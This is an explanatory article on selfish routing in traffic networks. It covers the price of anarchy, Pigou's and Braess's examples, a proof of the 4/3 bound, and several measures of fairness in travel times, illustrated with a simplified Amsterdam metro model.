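# Efficiency and fairness in selfish routing: what the price of anarchy says about who travels how long

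## How does selfish routing work, and what does the price of anarchy measure?

Selfish routing is a mathematical model of traffic in which every traveller takes the fastest route available, given the congestion that everyone else causes. Transport planners use the model, which dates from the 1950s, to predict how drivers will respond to a new road or a lower toll, and computer scientists apply it to data crossing a communication network. Its central finding is that when travellers choose their own routes, their total travel time is often higher than it could be if a coordinator assigned the routes. The price of anarchy measures this inefficiency by dividing the total travel time under selfish routing by the lowest total that any assignment of routes could achieve. A value of 1 means no time is wasted, and a value of 1.2 means the total travel time is 20% higher than necessary.

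Both numbers in that ratio are totals, so the ratio could be the same even if two people making the same trip spent very different times on the road. Whether an efficient traffic pattern is also fair is therefore a separate question, and the answer depends on how the model works.

### Roads, travellers and travel times

The network consists of junctions and one-way roads between them (a two-way street counts as two roads). Each group of travellers shares a start and an end point, called an origin-destination pair. The size of each group is fixed, so nobody gives up the trip because the roads are full.

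Every road has a travel-time function t(x), the time the road takes when an amount x of traffic uses it. This time is the same for all traffic on the road and never falls as traffic increases. A route's time is the sum of its roads' times. In the simplest case the function is linear, t(x) = ax + b, where b is the time on the empty road and a is the time added per unit of traffic. Planners usually prefer a steeper curve. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), a paper on traffic control, uses the customary one, T·(1 + 0.15·(x/C)⁴), where T is the time on the empty road and C is the road's capacity. Compared with the empty road, travel takes 15% longer at capacity and 3.4 times as long at twice capacity.

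The model also relies heavily on the assumption that travellers are so numerous that each is negligible, and that traffic behaves like a fluid that can split in any proportion. A single driver who changes route therefore has no effect on travel times. "One unit of traffic" means the whole population, and half a unit means half of it.

Networks in practice are much larger than the toy networks below. *Network Models of Route Choice*, an article from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, cites practical networks with over a million origin-destination pairs and a billion routes in use. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) gives examples of what planners want to know, such as how an extra freeway lane would affect traffic and emissions, or what effects a cheaper bridge or a new streetcar line would have.

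### Equilibrium and optimum

Wardrop's *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952) proposed two criteria for how traffic might spread over alternative routes. Under the first, every route in use takes the same time, and a single vehicle would be no faster on an unused route. Under the second, the average journey time is as low as possible. Wardrop thought the first quite likely in practice, since traffic should settle once no driver can gain by switching. He called the second the most efficient because it minimises the vehicle-hours spent on the journey. He conceded that drivers also care about comfort and the state of the roads, but left these out because he saw no easy way to allow for them.

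The first criterion describes a Wardrop equilibrium (here simply an equilibrium), a routing in which no traveller can shorten their own trip by changing route. The second describes the optimum, the routing with the lowest total travel time.

It follows from the definition of equilibrium that all used routes between the same origin and destination take the same time, and that no other route between them is faster. Suppose two such routes both carry traffic, and one takes 30 minutes and the other 25. A driver on the slower route could save five minutes by switching, because one extra car adds nothing to the congestion on the faster route, so this routing is not an equilibrium. Travel times can still differ between origin-destination pairs. At equilibrium, commuters from the north may all need 50 minutes and commuters from the south 20, since a northern commuter cannot choose to start in the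 south.

An equilibrium always exists. Roughgarden (2007), in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, credits the proof to Martin Beckmann, C. B. McGuire and Christopher Winsten, who in 1956 also showed that if a network has several equilibria, each road takes the same time in all of them. Every equilibrium therefore has the same total travel time, so the "worst" equilibrium in definitions of the price of anarchy can be any of them in this model. They proved these results by showing that equilibria minimise the sum, over all roads, of the area under the road's travel-time curve from zero up to its load. On a linear road, where travel time at load x is ax + b, this area is ax²/2 + bx, while the total time travellers spend on the road is x·(ax + b), or ax² + bx. Selfish travellers together minimise a sum that gives the congestion term half the weight it has in total travel time, which explains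 why they overuse roads that congest easily.

### Pigou's two roads

The standard example of the gap between equilibrium and optimum comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 imagined carts choosing between two roads to the same place. If drivers chose freely, the carts would spread out until both roads were equally troublesome, but moving a few carts to the other road might greatly relieve one and barely burden the other. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, traces the history of the example. Pigou used it to show that competitive industries with rising costs produce too much, not to study traffic. The economist Frank Knight answered in 1924 that a private owner of the congested road would charge a price that led to efficient use. Pigou dropped the example from his later editions, and transport economists revived it three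 decades later to study traffic.

In the usual example, one unit of traffic travels from one town to another by two roads. The long, wide road always takes 1 hour. The short, narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the traffic uses it.

At equilibrium, everyone takes the second road. It takes less than an hour, and is faster than the first road, unless everyone uses it, in which case the two roads take equally long. Each traveller then spends 1 hour, and the total travel time is 1.

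Now suppose a coordinator sends a share x of the travellers down the second road and the rest down the first. Those on the second road spend a total of x·x, and those on the first spend 1 − x. The combined total is x² − x + 1, which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The price of anarchy is the total under selfish routing, 1, divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

Half the travellers now arrive in 30 minutes. The other half still need an hour, so nobody is worse off, but people making the same trip now have different travel times. In *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, Roughgarden (2002) attributes the inefficiency to overuse of a road that is valuable in moderation. At equilibrium, the short road is so full that travellers are no better off than they would be without it.

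### Braess's extra link

In a second example, a new road makes everyone worse off. Before it is built, traffic again runs from one origin to one destination, over two routes with a midpoint each. The upper route starts with a narrow road that takes time x, where x is the amount of traffic on it, and ends with a wide road that always takes 1. The lower route has the wide road first and the narrow road second. One unit of traffic splits evenly, so each narrow road carries half a unit and everyone's trip takes 1/2 + 1 = 3/2. This equilibrium is also the optimum.

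If a link that takes no time opens from the midpoint of the upper route to the midpoint of the lower one, a driver can take the upper narrow road, cross over, and finish on the lower narrow road. With the old traffic pattern that trip would take 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1, less than the current 3/2, so drivers switch to it until all of them use it. Each narrow road then carries the full unit of traffic, and the trip takes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. No driver gains by switching back, because either of the old routes now also takes 1 + 1 = 2. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) point out in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that the optimum is unchanged. If a share y uses the link and the rest splits evenly between the old routes, the total travel time is 3/2 + y²/2, which is lowest when nobody uses the link. The price of anarchy was 1 before the link opened and is 4/3 afterwards.

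Dietrich Braess published the first such network in 1968, in a paper available in English as Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005), *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. In his milder example, each of six units of traffic takes 83 time units without the link and 92 with it. The harm also depends on demand. With two units of traffic in the same network, everyone uses the link and gains from it, and with twenty, nobody uses it.

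*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work that covers his traffic models, attributes the paradox to the difference between the equilibrium and the optimum. A coordinator who controls every route can never lose from an extra road, because the coordinator can always ignore it, but selfish drivers have no way of agreeing to do so.

### Marginal cost

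A driver choosing between two roads compares the time each would take. The driver's presence also slows down everybody else on the chosen road, and that delay plays no part in the choice. Marginal cost counts both. If x travellers each spend t(x) on a road, together they spend x·t(x), and the derivative of this product is

t(x) + x·t′(x).

The first term is the newcomer's own travel time. The second is the delay to the others, because each of the x travellers already there is delayed by t′(x) per unit of traffic added. For a linear road, the marginal cost is 2ax + b, which is the travel time ax + b with the congestion term doubled.

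Marginal cost gives a test for the optimum. Shifting a tiny amount of traffic from one route to another for the same trip raises the total travel time by the second route's marginal cost and lowers it by the first's, each multiplied by the amount shifted. At the optimum no shift can lower the total, so every route in use must have a marginal cost no higher than any alternative. This is Wardrop's equilibrium condition with marginal costs in place of travel times. The optimum is therefore what selfish travellers would produce if the time they experienced on each road were its marginal cost. Wardrop had already derived this optimality condition for parallel routes, by requiring the derivative of traffic times journey time to be equal on all routes in use.

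The converse also holds if the total time spent on each road, x·t(x), is a convex function of its traffic x (its graph curves upward or runs straight). In that case, a routing that no small shift can improve is the best one overall. The condition holds when t(x) is a linear function or polynomial with nonnegative coefficients.

In Pigou's example the marginal costs are 1 on the long road and 2x on the short one. Setting them equal gives x = 1/2, the even split, without a search for a minimum. The same method works on networks of any size. *Security-Induced Braess Paradoxes in Service Function Chain Orchestration* (2026), a paper about routing data through chains of network services, finds its optimum by doubling the congestion term in every linear delay, solving for an equilibrium, and then evaluating the resulting traffic under the original delays. The last step is needed because the optimum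 equalises marginal costs, while actual travel times can differ from route to route.

### The price of anarchy and the 4/3 bound

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case equilibria*, proposed measuring the harm from uncoordinated behaviour as the ratio between the worst equilibrium and the social optimum. Roughgarden and Tardos brought the idea to road traffic with total travel time as the yardstick:

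price of anarchy = total travel time at equilibrium ÷ total travel time at the optimum.

The price of anarchy can describe a single network or a whole class of networks. For a class, it is the largest ratio that any network in the class can reach or approach. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (2026), which studies private route recommendations, still uses the equilibrium, the optimum and the price of anarchy as its benchmarks.

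The price of anarchy is 4/3 in both Pigou's and Braess's networks, and no network with linear travel-time functions has a higher one. Roughgarden and Tardos first proved this bound. The proof below is a shorter one from *A geometric approach to the price of anarchy in nonatomic congestion games* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2008), with algebra instead of their picture.

Write x for a road's traffic at equilibrium and y for its traffic at the optimum. Freeze the travel time of every road at its equilibrium value t(x). At these frozen times all travellers are already on a fastest route, and no rearrangement can lower the total. Moving everyone to the optimum's routes while the times stay frozen therefore cannot help:

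sum of x·t(x) ≤ sum of y·t(x), over all roads.

The left side is the equilibrium total, E. The right side pairs the optimum's traffic with the wrong travel times, since y travellers would really experience t(y). To correct for this, split each term into y·t(y) plus y·(t(x) − t(y)). The first parts add up to the optimum total, O. On a linear road the second part is a·y·(x − y). For a given x, the product y·(x − y) is largest when y is half of x, and then it equals x²/4. The second part is thus at most ax²/4, which is no more than a quarter of x·(ax + b), the time spent on that road at equilibrium. Add over all roads and the result is

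E ≤ O + E/4, which rearranges to E ≤ (4/3)·O.

Pigou's roads meet the bound exactly. The short road has b = 0, and the optimum puts precisely half the equilibrium traffic on it.

The last step of the proof discards b, the time a road takes when empty, but on real roads this time is not zero. If it is at least a fraction h of the equilibrium time on every road, the same algebra gives a bound of 4/(3 + h). When rush hour at most doubles the time on each road, h is 1/2 and the price of anarchy cannot exceed 8/7, about 1.14. Correa and colleagues derive similar bounds for more general functions and use them to explain why measured ratios tend to be well below the worst case.

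The worst case for linear functions also depends on the assumption that each traveller is negligible. It rises to 5/2 when each traveller controls a whole unit of traffic (Sakos, 2025, *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*).

### Steeper roads

The waste can be greater when travel-time functions are curved. If the travel time on Pigou's short road is x^p instead of x, for some power p, selfish travellers still all take the short road and each spend an hour on it. But the optimal total travel time falls, because for large p the short road is almost instantaneous until it is nearly full, so keeping a small share of the traffic off it lets the rest through in very little time. The optimal total is 1 − p·(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p), which tends to zero as p grows.

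Roughgarden proved that the modified Pigou network is the worst case among all networks whose travel-time functions are polynomials of degree at most p with nonnegative coefficients. The price of anarchy for that class is 1 divided by the formula just given.

| Degree p | Share on the short road at the optimum | Total at the optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.333 |
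| 2 | 0.577 | 0.615 | 1.626 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.528 | 1.896 |
| 4 | 0.669 | 0.465 | 2.151 |
| 10 | 0.787 | 0.285 | 3.512 |

The price of anarchy grows like p/ln p for large degrees p, so no single bound covers all degrees. The degree 4 row applies to the planners' curve described earlier.

Roughgarden proved that, as long as the class of travel-time functions includes the constants, a network of two parallel roads attains the worst ratio possible in any network, or comes arbitrarily close to it. One might expect a larger network, where many groups get in each other's way, to allow more waste. The proof of the 4/3 bound suggests why it does not, since the decisive inequality holds on each road separately, regardless of the network's shape.

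Roughgarden and Tardos showed that total travel time at equilibrium is never more than the optimal total for twice as much traffic, however steeply travel times rise with congestion. If travel times are linear functions of traffic, the bound holds with only 25% more traffic. A planner who cannot control routes can read this as a statement about capacity, although in a network that congests badly, the optimal total for doubled traffic may be so high that the bound guarantees little.

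### Two sums over all travellers

*Endogenous Information in Routing Games* (2026) gives two equivalent ways to compute total travel time. One multiplies the number of travellers on each route by the time the route takes, then adds over routes. The other multiplies the traffic on each road by the time the road takes, then adds over roads. The second method uses no information about who is on a road or where they are going, so the traffic loads on the roads are enough to determine the total, but not how long any particular person travels.

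In a network made of two copies of Pigou's pair of roads joined end to end, everyone has to cross both stretches. At the optimum, half the traffic on each stretch uses the short road, which takes half an hour, and the other half uses the long road, which takes an hour. A coordinator could give the same people the short road both times, so that they arrive after 1 hour and everyone else after 2, or give each person the short road once, so that everyone arrives after an hour and a half. Every road carries the same traffic in both cases, so the total travel time is 3/2 in both. The equilibrium total is 2, so the price of anarchy is 4/3 either way.

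The price of anarchy is the same whether it compares total or average travel times, because averaging divides both totals by the same number of travellers. With several origin-destination pairs, everyone in a pair has the same travel time at equilibrium, and the total is the sum of each pair's travel time multiplied by its number of travellers. If a thousand people in one pair each travel ten minutes longer and a thousand in another each travel ten minutes less, the total stays the same.

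Total travel time is only one way to judge a routing. The ratio that Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou first studied compared loads on the most congested link, and Roughgarden and Tardos used the sum of travel times instead when they took up road traffic. In 1968, Braess called a routing optimal when it made the longest travel time as short as possible. He remarked that the average would serve about as well for his results and that the choice between the two could not be made mathematically, and he left it to traffic planners. However, Braess and colleagues ask in a footnote whether anyone can be required to accept a long drive to lower the mean.

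## What does it mean for travel times to be fair?

Fairness in traffic routing can mean that people making the same trip take equally long, that no one travels longer than they would if all drivers chose their own routes, or that people in different parts of a city spend equal time on the road. Researchers have proposed measures for each, and the same routing can be perfectly fair on one and very unequal on another.

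### An optimum with a few very long trips

A small change to Pigou's two roads produces an optimum that many people would call unfair. *How Unfair is Optimal Routing?* (Roughgarden, 2002) uses a version in which the short road still takes x hours when a share x of the traffic is on it, but the long road always takes slightly less than 2 hours, say 1.8.

At equilibrium, everyone uses the short road and travels for 1 hour, because the other road takes 1.8 hours. At the optimum, an extra traveller would add the same amount to the total travel time on either road, so 2x = 1.8 and x = 0.9, where x is the share of travellers on the short road. These 90% travel for 0.9 hours, and the other 10% travel for 1.8 hours. The total travel time is 0.9·0.9 + 0.1·1.8 = 0.99, compared with 1 at equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is only about 1.01.

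The coordinator saves 1% of the total by making one traveller in ten drive 80% longer than before. If the long road takes almost 2 hours, even fewer people take it at the optimum, but their travel time nearly doubles. Roughgarden calls them "martyrs" and doubts they would appreciate the sacrifice.

### Measures for people making the same trip

Jahn, Möhring and colleagues (2002) were working on navigation systems that recommend routes, and expected drivers to reject a route that took too long. Their paper, *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*, defines four kinds of unfairness. Each is a ratio for an individual driver, and the unfairness of a routing is the highest ratio of any driver in any origin-destination pair.

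Loaded unfairness compares drivers with one another, using the travel times they actually experience:

loaded unfairness = longest time on a used route ÷ shortest time on a used route.

Both routes must connect the same origin and destination. In the example, the ratio is 1.8/0.9 = 2. At equilibrium it is always 1, because all used routes between two points take equally long. Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish versus Coordinated Routing in Network Games*, calls the equilibrium fair for this reason.

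Equilibrium unfairness compares drivers with what they would experience under selfish routing:

equilibrium unfairness = longest time on a used route ÷ the pair's travel time at equilibrium.

This gives 1.8/1 = 1.8. Roughgarden introduced the measure because he wanted to know how much worse off the optimum could make someone. Jahn and colleagues think drivers are more likely to compare themselves with each other, since they typically do not know how long their trip would take at equilibrium. Equilibrium unfairness measures harm, so a value below 1 means that everyone has gained. In Braess's network with the extra link, for example, everyone's trip takes 3/2 at the optimum and 2 at equilibrium, so the ratio is 3/4.

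Normal-length unfairness depends on a "normal length" that the planner gives each road in advance. This could be its distance, its travel time when empty or its travel time at equilibrium, as long as it does not change with the routing under examination:

normal-length unfairness = normal length of the longest used route ÷ normal length of the shortest route available.

If normal lengths are equilibrium times, the long road in the example has length 1.8 and the short one has length 1, so the ratio is 1.8. If the planner uses distance instead and both roads cover the same distance, the ratio is 1. With this measure, a planner can tell which routes are acceptable before knowing how the traffic will spread. Jahn and colleagues found loaded unfairness hard to control directly, so they limited normal-length unfairness instead. But a route of acceptable normal length may still be badly congested.

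Free-flow unfairness compares a driver's travel time with the fastest possible trip on empty roads:

free-flow unfairness = longest time on a used route ÷ shortest time between the same points without traffic.

This ratio has no finite value in the example, because the short road takes no time when empty. On more realistic roads it mostly measures congestion. Jahn and colleagues computed it for Sioux Falls, a small standard test network, leaving out the worst-off 1% of drivers. The highest remaining ratio was about 5.1 at equilibrium and 4.6 at the optimum. By this measure the equilibrium is less fair than the optimum, even though people making the same trip take equally long at equilibrium.

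### Averages and spreads

All four ratios depend on whoever has the worst experience, however few people share it. Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026), in *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*, object that a single outlier can therefore decide the result. They propose an alternative:

average unfairness = average time of the pair ÷ shortest time on a used route.

With several pairs, they again take the highest value. In the example, average unfairness is 0.99/0.9 = 1.1. This is the travellers' average envy, if each traveller's envy is defined as their own travel time divided by that of the fastest traveller. Ninety per cent have an envy of 1 and ten per cent have an envy of 2. It is also the envy a traveller should expect if the coordinator assigns the routes by lottery.

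The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income and wealth, can also measure inequality of travel times. It is half the average difference between the travel times of two randomly chosen travellers, divided by the average travel time. Zero means that everyone takes equally long, and values near 1 mean extreme inequality. In the example, two random travellers are on different roads with probability 2·0.9·0.1 = 0.18, in which case their times differ by 0.9. The average difference is therefore 0.162, and dividing half of that by the average time of 0.99 gives an index of about 0.08. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (2021) proposes this use of the index for travellers who share an origin and a destination.

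Maximum travel time is the time of the longest trip in the network. Stier-Moses studies routings that make it as short as possible. In the example it is 1.8 at the optimum and 1 at equilibrium, and with a single origin-destination pair the ratio of the two is the optimum's equilibrium unfairness. In a large network, however, the maximum is a poor measure of most people's travel times. If the longest commute in a city takes 90 minutes, a coordinator could lengthen somebody else's trip from ten minutes to thirty without changing the maximum.

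| Measure | Optimum | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded unfairness | 2 | 1 |
| Equilibrium unfairness | 1.8 | 1 |
| Normal-length unfairness (equilibrium times as lengths) | 1.8 | 1 |
| Average unfairness | 1.1 | 1 |
| Gini index | 0.08 | 0 |
| Maximum travel time (hours) | 1.8 | 1 |
| Total travel time | 0.99 | 1 |

The optimum is less fair than the equilibrium by every measure in the table, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. A loaded unfairness of 2 and a Gini index of 0.08 may give very different impressions of the same traffic.

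### How the measures relate

Su and colleagues proved how loaded, equilibrium and average unfairness relate to each other.

Average unfairness is never higher than loaded unfairness, because both have the same denominator, the shortest time on a used route, and the average time cannot exceed the longest. The two are equal only if everyone in the pair takes equally long, and then both are 1. This holds for any routing, optimal or not.

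In general, either loaded or equilibrium unfairness can be larger. But at the optimum of a network with a single origin-destination pair, loaded unfairness is higher unless both equal 1. The fastest travellers at the optimum cannot take longer than the equilibrium time, because then everyone would be slower than at equilibrium and total travel time would not be the lowest possible. Dividing the longest time by the fastest travellers' time therefore gives at least as large a number as dividing it by the equilibrium time.

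Average unfairness and equilibrium unfairness are unrelated, even at an optimum with one origin-destination pair. Suppose the long road takes only 0.1 hours instead of 1.8. At equilibrium, a tenth of the traffic uses the short road, the rest uses the long one, and everyone needs 0.1 hours. At the optimum, the fraction x on the short road satisfies 2x = 0.1, so only 5% use it. They arrive after 0.05 hours, while the other 95% still need 0.1. Nobody travels longer than at equilibrium, so equilibrium unfairness is 1. But 95% of the traffic takes twice as long as the rest, so average unfairness is 1.95.

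| Time on the long road | Share on the short road at the optimum | Loaded | Equilibrium | Average | Gini index | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 1.01 |
| 1.0 (Pigou) | 50% | 2 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.17 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 2 | 1.0 | 1.95 | 0.02 | 1.03 |

Loaded unfairness is 2 in all three cases, even though a small minority has the slow trip in the first optimum and the fast trip in the last. Equilibrium unfairness distinguishes these two cases. Average unfairness is highest in the last case because it compares everyone with the fastest traveller, and a large majority takes twice as long. The Gini index is lowest there because two randomly chosen people will usually both be on the long road and have the same travel time.

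The two measures disagree more when travel time rises more steeply with traffic. Su and colleagues let the short road take x^n hours. As the long road's time shrinks towards zero, average unfairness at the optimum approaches n + 1 while equilibrium unfairness stays at 1. As the long road's time rises towards n + 1, equilibrium unfairness approaches n + 1 and average unfairness falls towards 1. In the curve planners usually use, n is 4, so a routing could be close to 5 on one measure and close to 1 on the other.

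Which of them matters more depends on the complaint. Someone who objects to harming some people to reduce total travel time has little reason to worry about the 0.1-hour road, where the coordinator harms no one. Someone who thinks that people with the same claim to a fast road should share it equally will object to both optima and, judging by how many people are left out, will find the 0.1-hour road worse.

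The difference also appears on real street maps. In Friedrichshain, a district of Berlin, Jahn and colleagues found that at the optimum, 1% of drivers took more than about twice as long as the fastest driver on the same trip, while 1% took more than 25% longer than they would have at equilibrium. More of the inequality seems to come from drivers who saved a lot of time than from drivers who lost time.

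### Who takes which road, and when

The same traffic on every road can be fair or unfair, depending on which travellers take which roads. Consider the optimum in a network made of two copies of Pigou's roads joined end to end. If the same half of the travellers gets the short road both times, loaded unfairness is 2, average unfairness is 3/2 and equilibrium unfairness is 1. If each traveller gets the short road once, the values are 1, 1 and 3/4. Equilibrium unfairness is measured against the 2 hours that everyone needs at equilibrium.

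Su and colleagues base a network's single figure for loaded unfairness on its least fair optimum, although they note that a planner might prefer to look for the fairest. That search can be difficult because, according to Jahn and colleagues, it is NP-hard to split given road loads into routes that all respect a limit on normal length, even when such a split exists. No known method does this for every network in time polynomial in the network's size.

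A coordinator can also even out travel times over several days. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy* (2025) adds up each driver's daily deviations from the average time for their trip, so a slow Monday can cancel out a fast Tuesday. Its measure of inequity is the mean of the squared sums, divided by the trip's average time so that short and long trips are comparable. Suppose the coordinator in the 1.8-hour example divides the travellers into ten equal groups and sends a different group down the long road each day. Loaded unfairness is still 2 on any one day, but after ten days everyone has spent 9·0.9 + 1.8 = 9.9 hours travelling, compared with 10 at equilibrium, and the accumulated inequity is zero. This is an improvement if the same people travel every day, but someone who makes the trip only once may still spend 1.8 hours on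 it.

The phrase "the fastest route" is also ambiguous. Jahn and colleagues informally describe unfairness as the cost of a recommended route compared with the fastest one the driver could have taken, but their formula for loaded unfairness includes only routes that somebody uses. At the optimum of Braess's network, nobody uses the extra link and every driver takes 3/2, so loaded unfairness is 1. A single driver who crossed the link would arrive after 1, so each driver has a reason to leave the recommended route even though all travel times are equal. Loaded unfairness is 1 at every equilibrium, but it can also be 1 in a routing that is not an equilibrium.

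### Comparing people who make different trips

Loaded and average unfairness only compare people who share an origin and a destination. In *Fairness and Optimality in Routing*, Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2025) defend this restriction for a closely related measure, the envy ratio. It applies when travellers are modelled as individuals instead of a fluid, and is the smallest number α, at least 1, such that nobody takes more than α times as long as another person with the same choice of routes. They argue that when people have different choices of routes, their travel times may differ because of distance rather than unfairness. Su and colleagues also treat different origin-destination pairs as incomparable.

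There are good reasons for this view. A person who lives 40 kilometres from work will nearly always travel longer than one who lives 5 kilometres away, however the coordinator assigns routes. If such differences counted as unfair, every city with both long and short commutes would have an unfair traffic pattern. Envy is also easier to interpret between people making the same trip, since either could take the other's route, and any difference in their travel times is due only to the coordinator's choice of which route each person takes.

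Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, start from the opposite principle, that the place where a person starts should not decide how long they travel. For two groups going to the same destination, they use

source disparity = average time from the first starting point − average time from the second.

A value of zero means perfect fairness, and a positive value means people from the first starting point take longer. The idea comes from urban planning, where location matters because it determines which jobs and services people can reach. Michailidis and colleagues also connect it to "independence", a criterion from research on fair algorithms under which a person's outcome should not depend on their group. They add that different demographic groups often live in different parts of a city, so a disadvantage for one starting point can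 also disadvantage one group of people.

Distance is a weak justification for unequal travel times when the routing creates the difference between two places. Su and colleagues give an example, though for another purpose. A quarter of the traffic starts at A and three quarters at B, and everyone has the same destination. The only road from B takes x hours when it carries x units of traffic. Travellers from A can use a direct road that always takes 1.5 hours, or a link to B that takes no time, followed by the road from B.

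At equilibrium, everyone from A goes through B, so the road from B carries all the traffic and every trip takes 1 hour. At the optimum, everyone from A uses the direct road and needs 1.5 hours, while the less crowded road from B takes only 0.75. The total travel time falls from 1 to about 0.94. Loaded and average unfairness are both 1, because people with the same starting point take equally long. But those from A travel twice as long as those from B, and 50% longer than they did at equilibrium. Source disparity rises from zero to 0.75 hours. Distance does not explain this disparity, because on empty roads A and B are equally far from the destination in travel time.

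Equilibrium unfairness is 1.5 here, which reflects the harm to travellers from A but not the gain to those from B. Loaded unfairness would be 2 if it included comparisons between the two groups. Su and colleagues show that with such comparisons, loaded unfairness at the optimum is at least as high as equilibrium unfairness, as it is for a single origin-destination pair.

Source disparity does not separate the effect of distance from the effect of routing, so a village far from the centre will have a disadvantage under any routing. This may be useful to a transport authority deciding where to build the next metro line, because it can improve poor access to the centre, whereas a navigation service can only recommend routes. Source disparity also compares averages, so it can miss unequal treatment within each group. If two suburbs each have their own pair of roads like those in the 1.8-hour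 example, the average travel time is 0.99 hours in both and the disparity is zero, even though a tenth of the travellers from each suburb take twice as long as the rest.

The Gini index also depends on whom it includes. *Fair Railway Network Design* (2024) applies it to all trips within a country, for each of nine countries, instead of to one origin-destination pair. A country with both short and long journeys will then have a positive index even if people making the same journey always take the same time. This makes the index more useful for comparing two possible rail networks for one country, where the cities stay fixed and only the connections change, than for judging whether a single network treats its passengers fairly.

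One possible compromise is to divide each travel time by some baseline, which Gollapudi and colleagues remark might be necessary when people have different endpoints. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026), a study of self-driving vehicle fleets, does something similar. It removes the delay typical of trips of a given length, then compares the remaining delay between a city's taxi zones. Trip length explains some of the inequality between zones, but differences remain after this correction, and neighbouring zones tend to have similar advantages or disadvantages. The differences grow as demand rises in all three cities studied and under all three methods of coordinating the vehicles. They are consistently larger between the zones where trips start than between the zones where they end.

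## Can an equilibrium be fully efficient and still unequal?

At equilibrium, people making the same trip always take equally long, so any inequality is between groups making different trips. These groups can have very different travel times even when the price of anarchy is 1, meaning that no coordinator could lower the total travel time. They can also have identical travel times when the total is a third higher than necessary. An equilibrium can therefore be efficient, equal, both or neither. In the examples below, an equilibrium is equal if its source disparity, the difference between the two groups' average travel times, is zero.

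### The Amsterdam metro

Michailidis and colleagues built a simplified model of the Amsterdam metro with five stations. A hundred travellers start at West (Sloterdijk station) and a hundred at East (Bijlmer Arena), and all are going to Central. On the way they pass through South, Amstel or both. A section of track takes t·(1 + x/200) minutes, where t is the travel time on an empty train and x is the number of travellers using the section. A section therefore takes twice as long when it carries all 200 travellers as when it is empty. The extra minutes represent crowding, which affects passengers' choices much as a longer ride would.

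Before the North–South line opened in 2018, travellers from West had only one route, through South and Amstel. Travellers from East normally went straight to Amstel and shared the last section with them. At equilibrium, the total travel time was 9,700 minutes and the source disparity, the difference between the two groups' average times, was 27 minutes. Each group had a hundred travellers, so the averages were 62 minutes from West and 35 from East.

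The section times in a shorter version of the paper by Michailidis and colleagues confirm this. From West, the three sections take 17, 11 and 10 minutes on empty trains. Half of all travellers use each of the first two, and everyone uses the last, so the trip takes 17·1.5 + 11·1.5 + 10·2 = 62 minutes. From East, it takes 10·1.5 + 10·2 = 35 minutes.

The price of anarchy is still 1, because no other routing is better. Travellers from West have only one route. Those from East could detour through South, but that would take them more than 51 minutes and make the trains from West more crowded. If every group had only one route, the price of anarchy would be 1 by definition, however long anyone travelled.

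Michailidis and colleagues also calculated results for the current network and for a possible future line from West to Amstel. They report a price of anarchy of 1.0 in all three phases.

| Network | Total (minutes) | Average from West | Average from East | Source disparity | Difference on empty trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line | 9,700 | 62.0 | 35.0 | 27.00 | 18 |
| With the North–South line | 7,349 | 43.6 | 29.9 | 13.75 | 9 |
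| With a West–Amstel line as well | 6,648 | 35.5 | 31.0 | 4.52 | 4 |

The published figures for the last two phases describe the optimum, which differs slightly from the equilibrium. In the second phase, for example, they describe a routing where two travellers from East go through South and need 33 minutes, although the usual route takes 30. The equilibrium in that phase has a total of 7,350 and a disparity of 13.5 minutes. In the third phase, the total is about 6,700, the disparity is about 4.1 minutes and the price of anarchy is 1.008. The correction hardly affects the comparison, and the first phase, where the inequality is largest, is exactly efficient.

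The new lines cut total travel time by almost a third and the disparity by more than four fifths. The price of anarchy barely changed, because it compares the equilibrium with the best routing on the same network, and the new lines improved both. A price of anarchy of 1 therefore means only that passengers make the best use of the existing lines, which may still serve the city poorly.

### Equal times with and without waste

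Michailidis and colleagues' second network is a version of Braess's network with two origins. Again, a hundred travellers start at each origin, and all share a destination. The correct travel-time functions appear in an earlier paper, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2025), *Understanding Fairness in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*.

Each group has two routes. The upper route starts on a narrow road that only that group uses, where the travel time equals the share of the group on it, and ends on a wide road that always takes 1. The lower route starts on a wide road that takes 1 and ends on a narrow road open to both groups, where the travel time equals the share of all 200 travellers on it.

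As in Braess's original network, traffic splits evenly at equilibrium and every trip takes 3/2. The total travel time is 300, which is the optimum, so this equilibrium is both efficient and equal.

With Braess's extra link open again, everyone combines the two narrow roads, and every trip takes 2 units of time. The total rises to 400 while the optimum stays at 300, so the equilibrium is inefficient, with a price of anarchy of 1.33. It is still equal, with zero source disparity, because both groups lose the same half unit of time.

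Equal travel times do not require equal opportunities either. The 2025 paper adds a second free link, from the first origin to the second. Travellers from the first origin now have six routes, while those from the second still have three. The extra routes save no time at equilibrium, because they replace one full narrow road with another, and everyone's travel time is still 2.

These results assume that travellers know how long each route takes. If one group learns this faster than the other, disparities can appear in both networks.

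### Why efficiency does not imply equality

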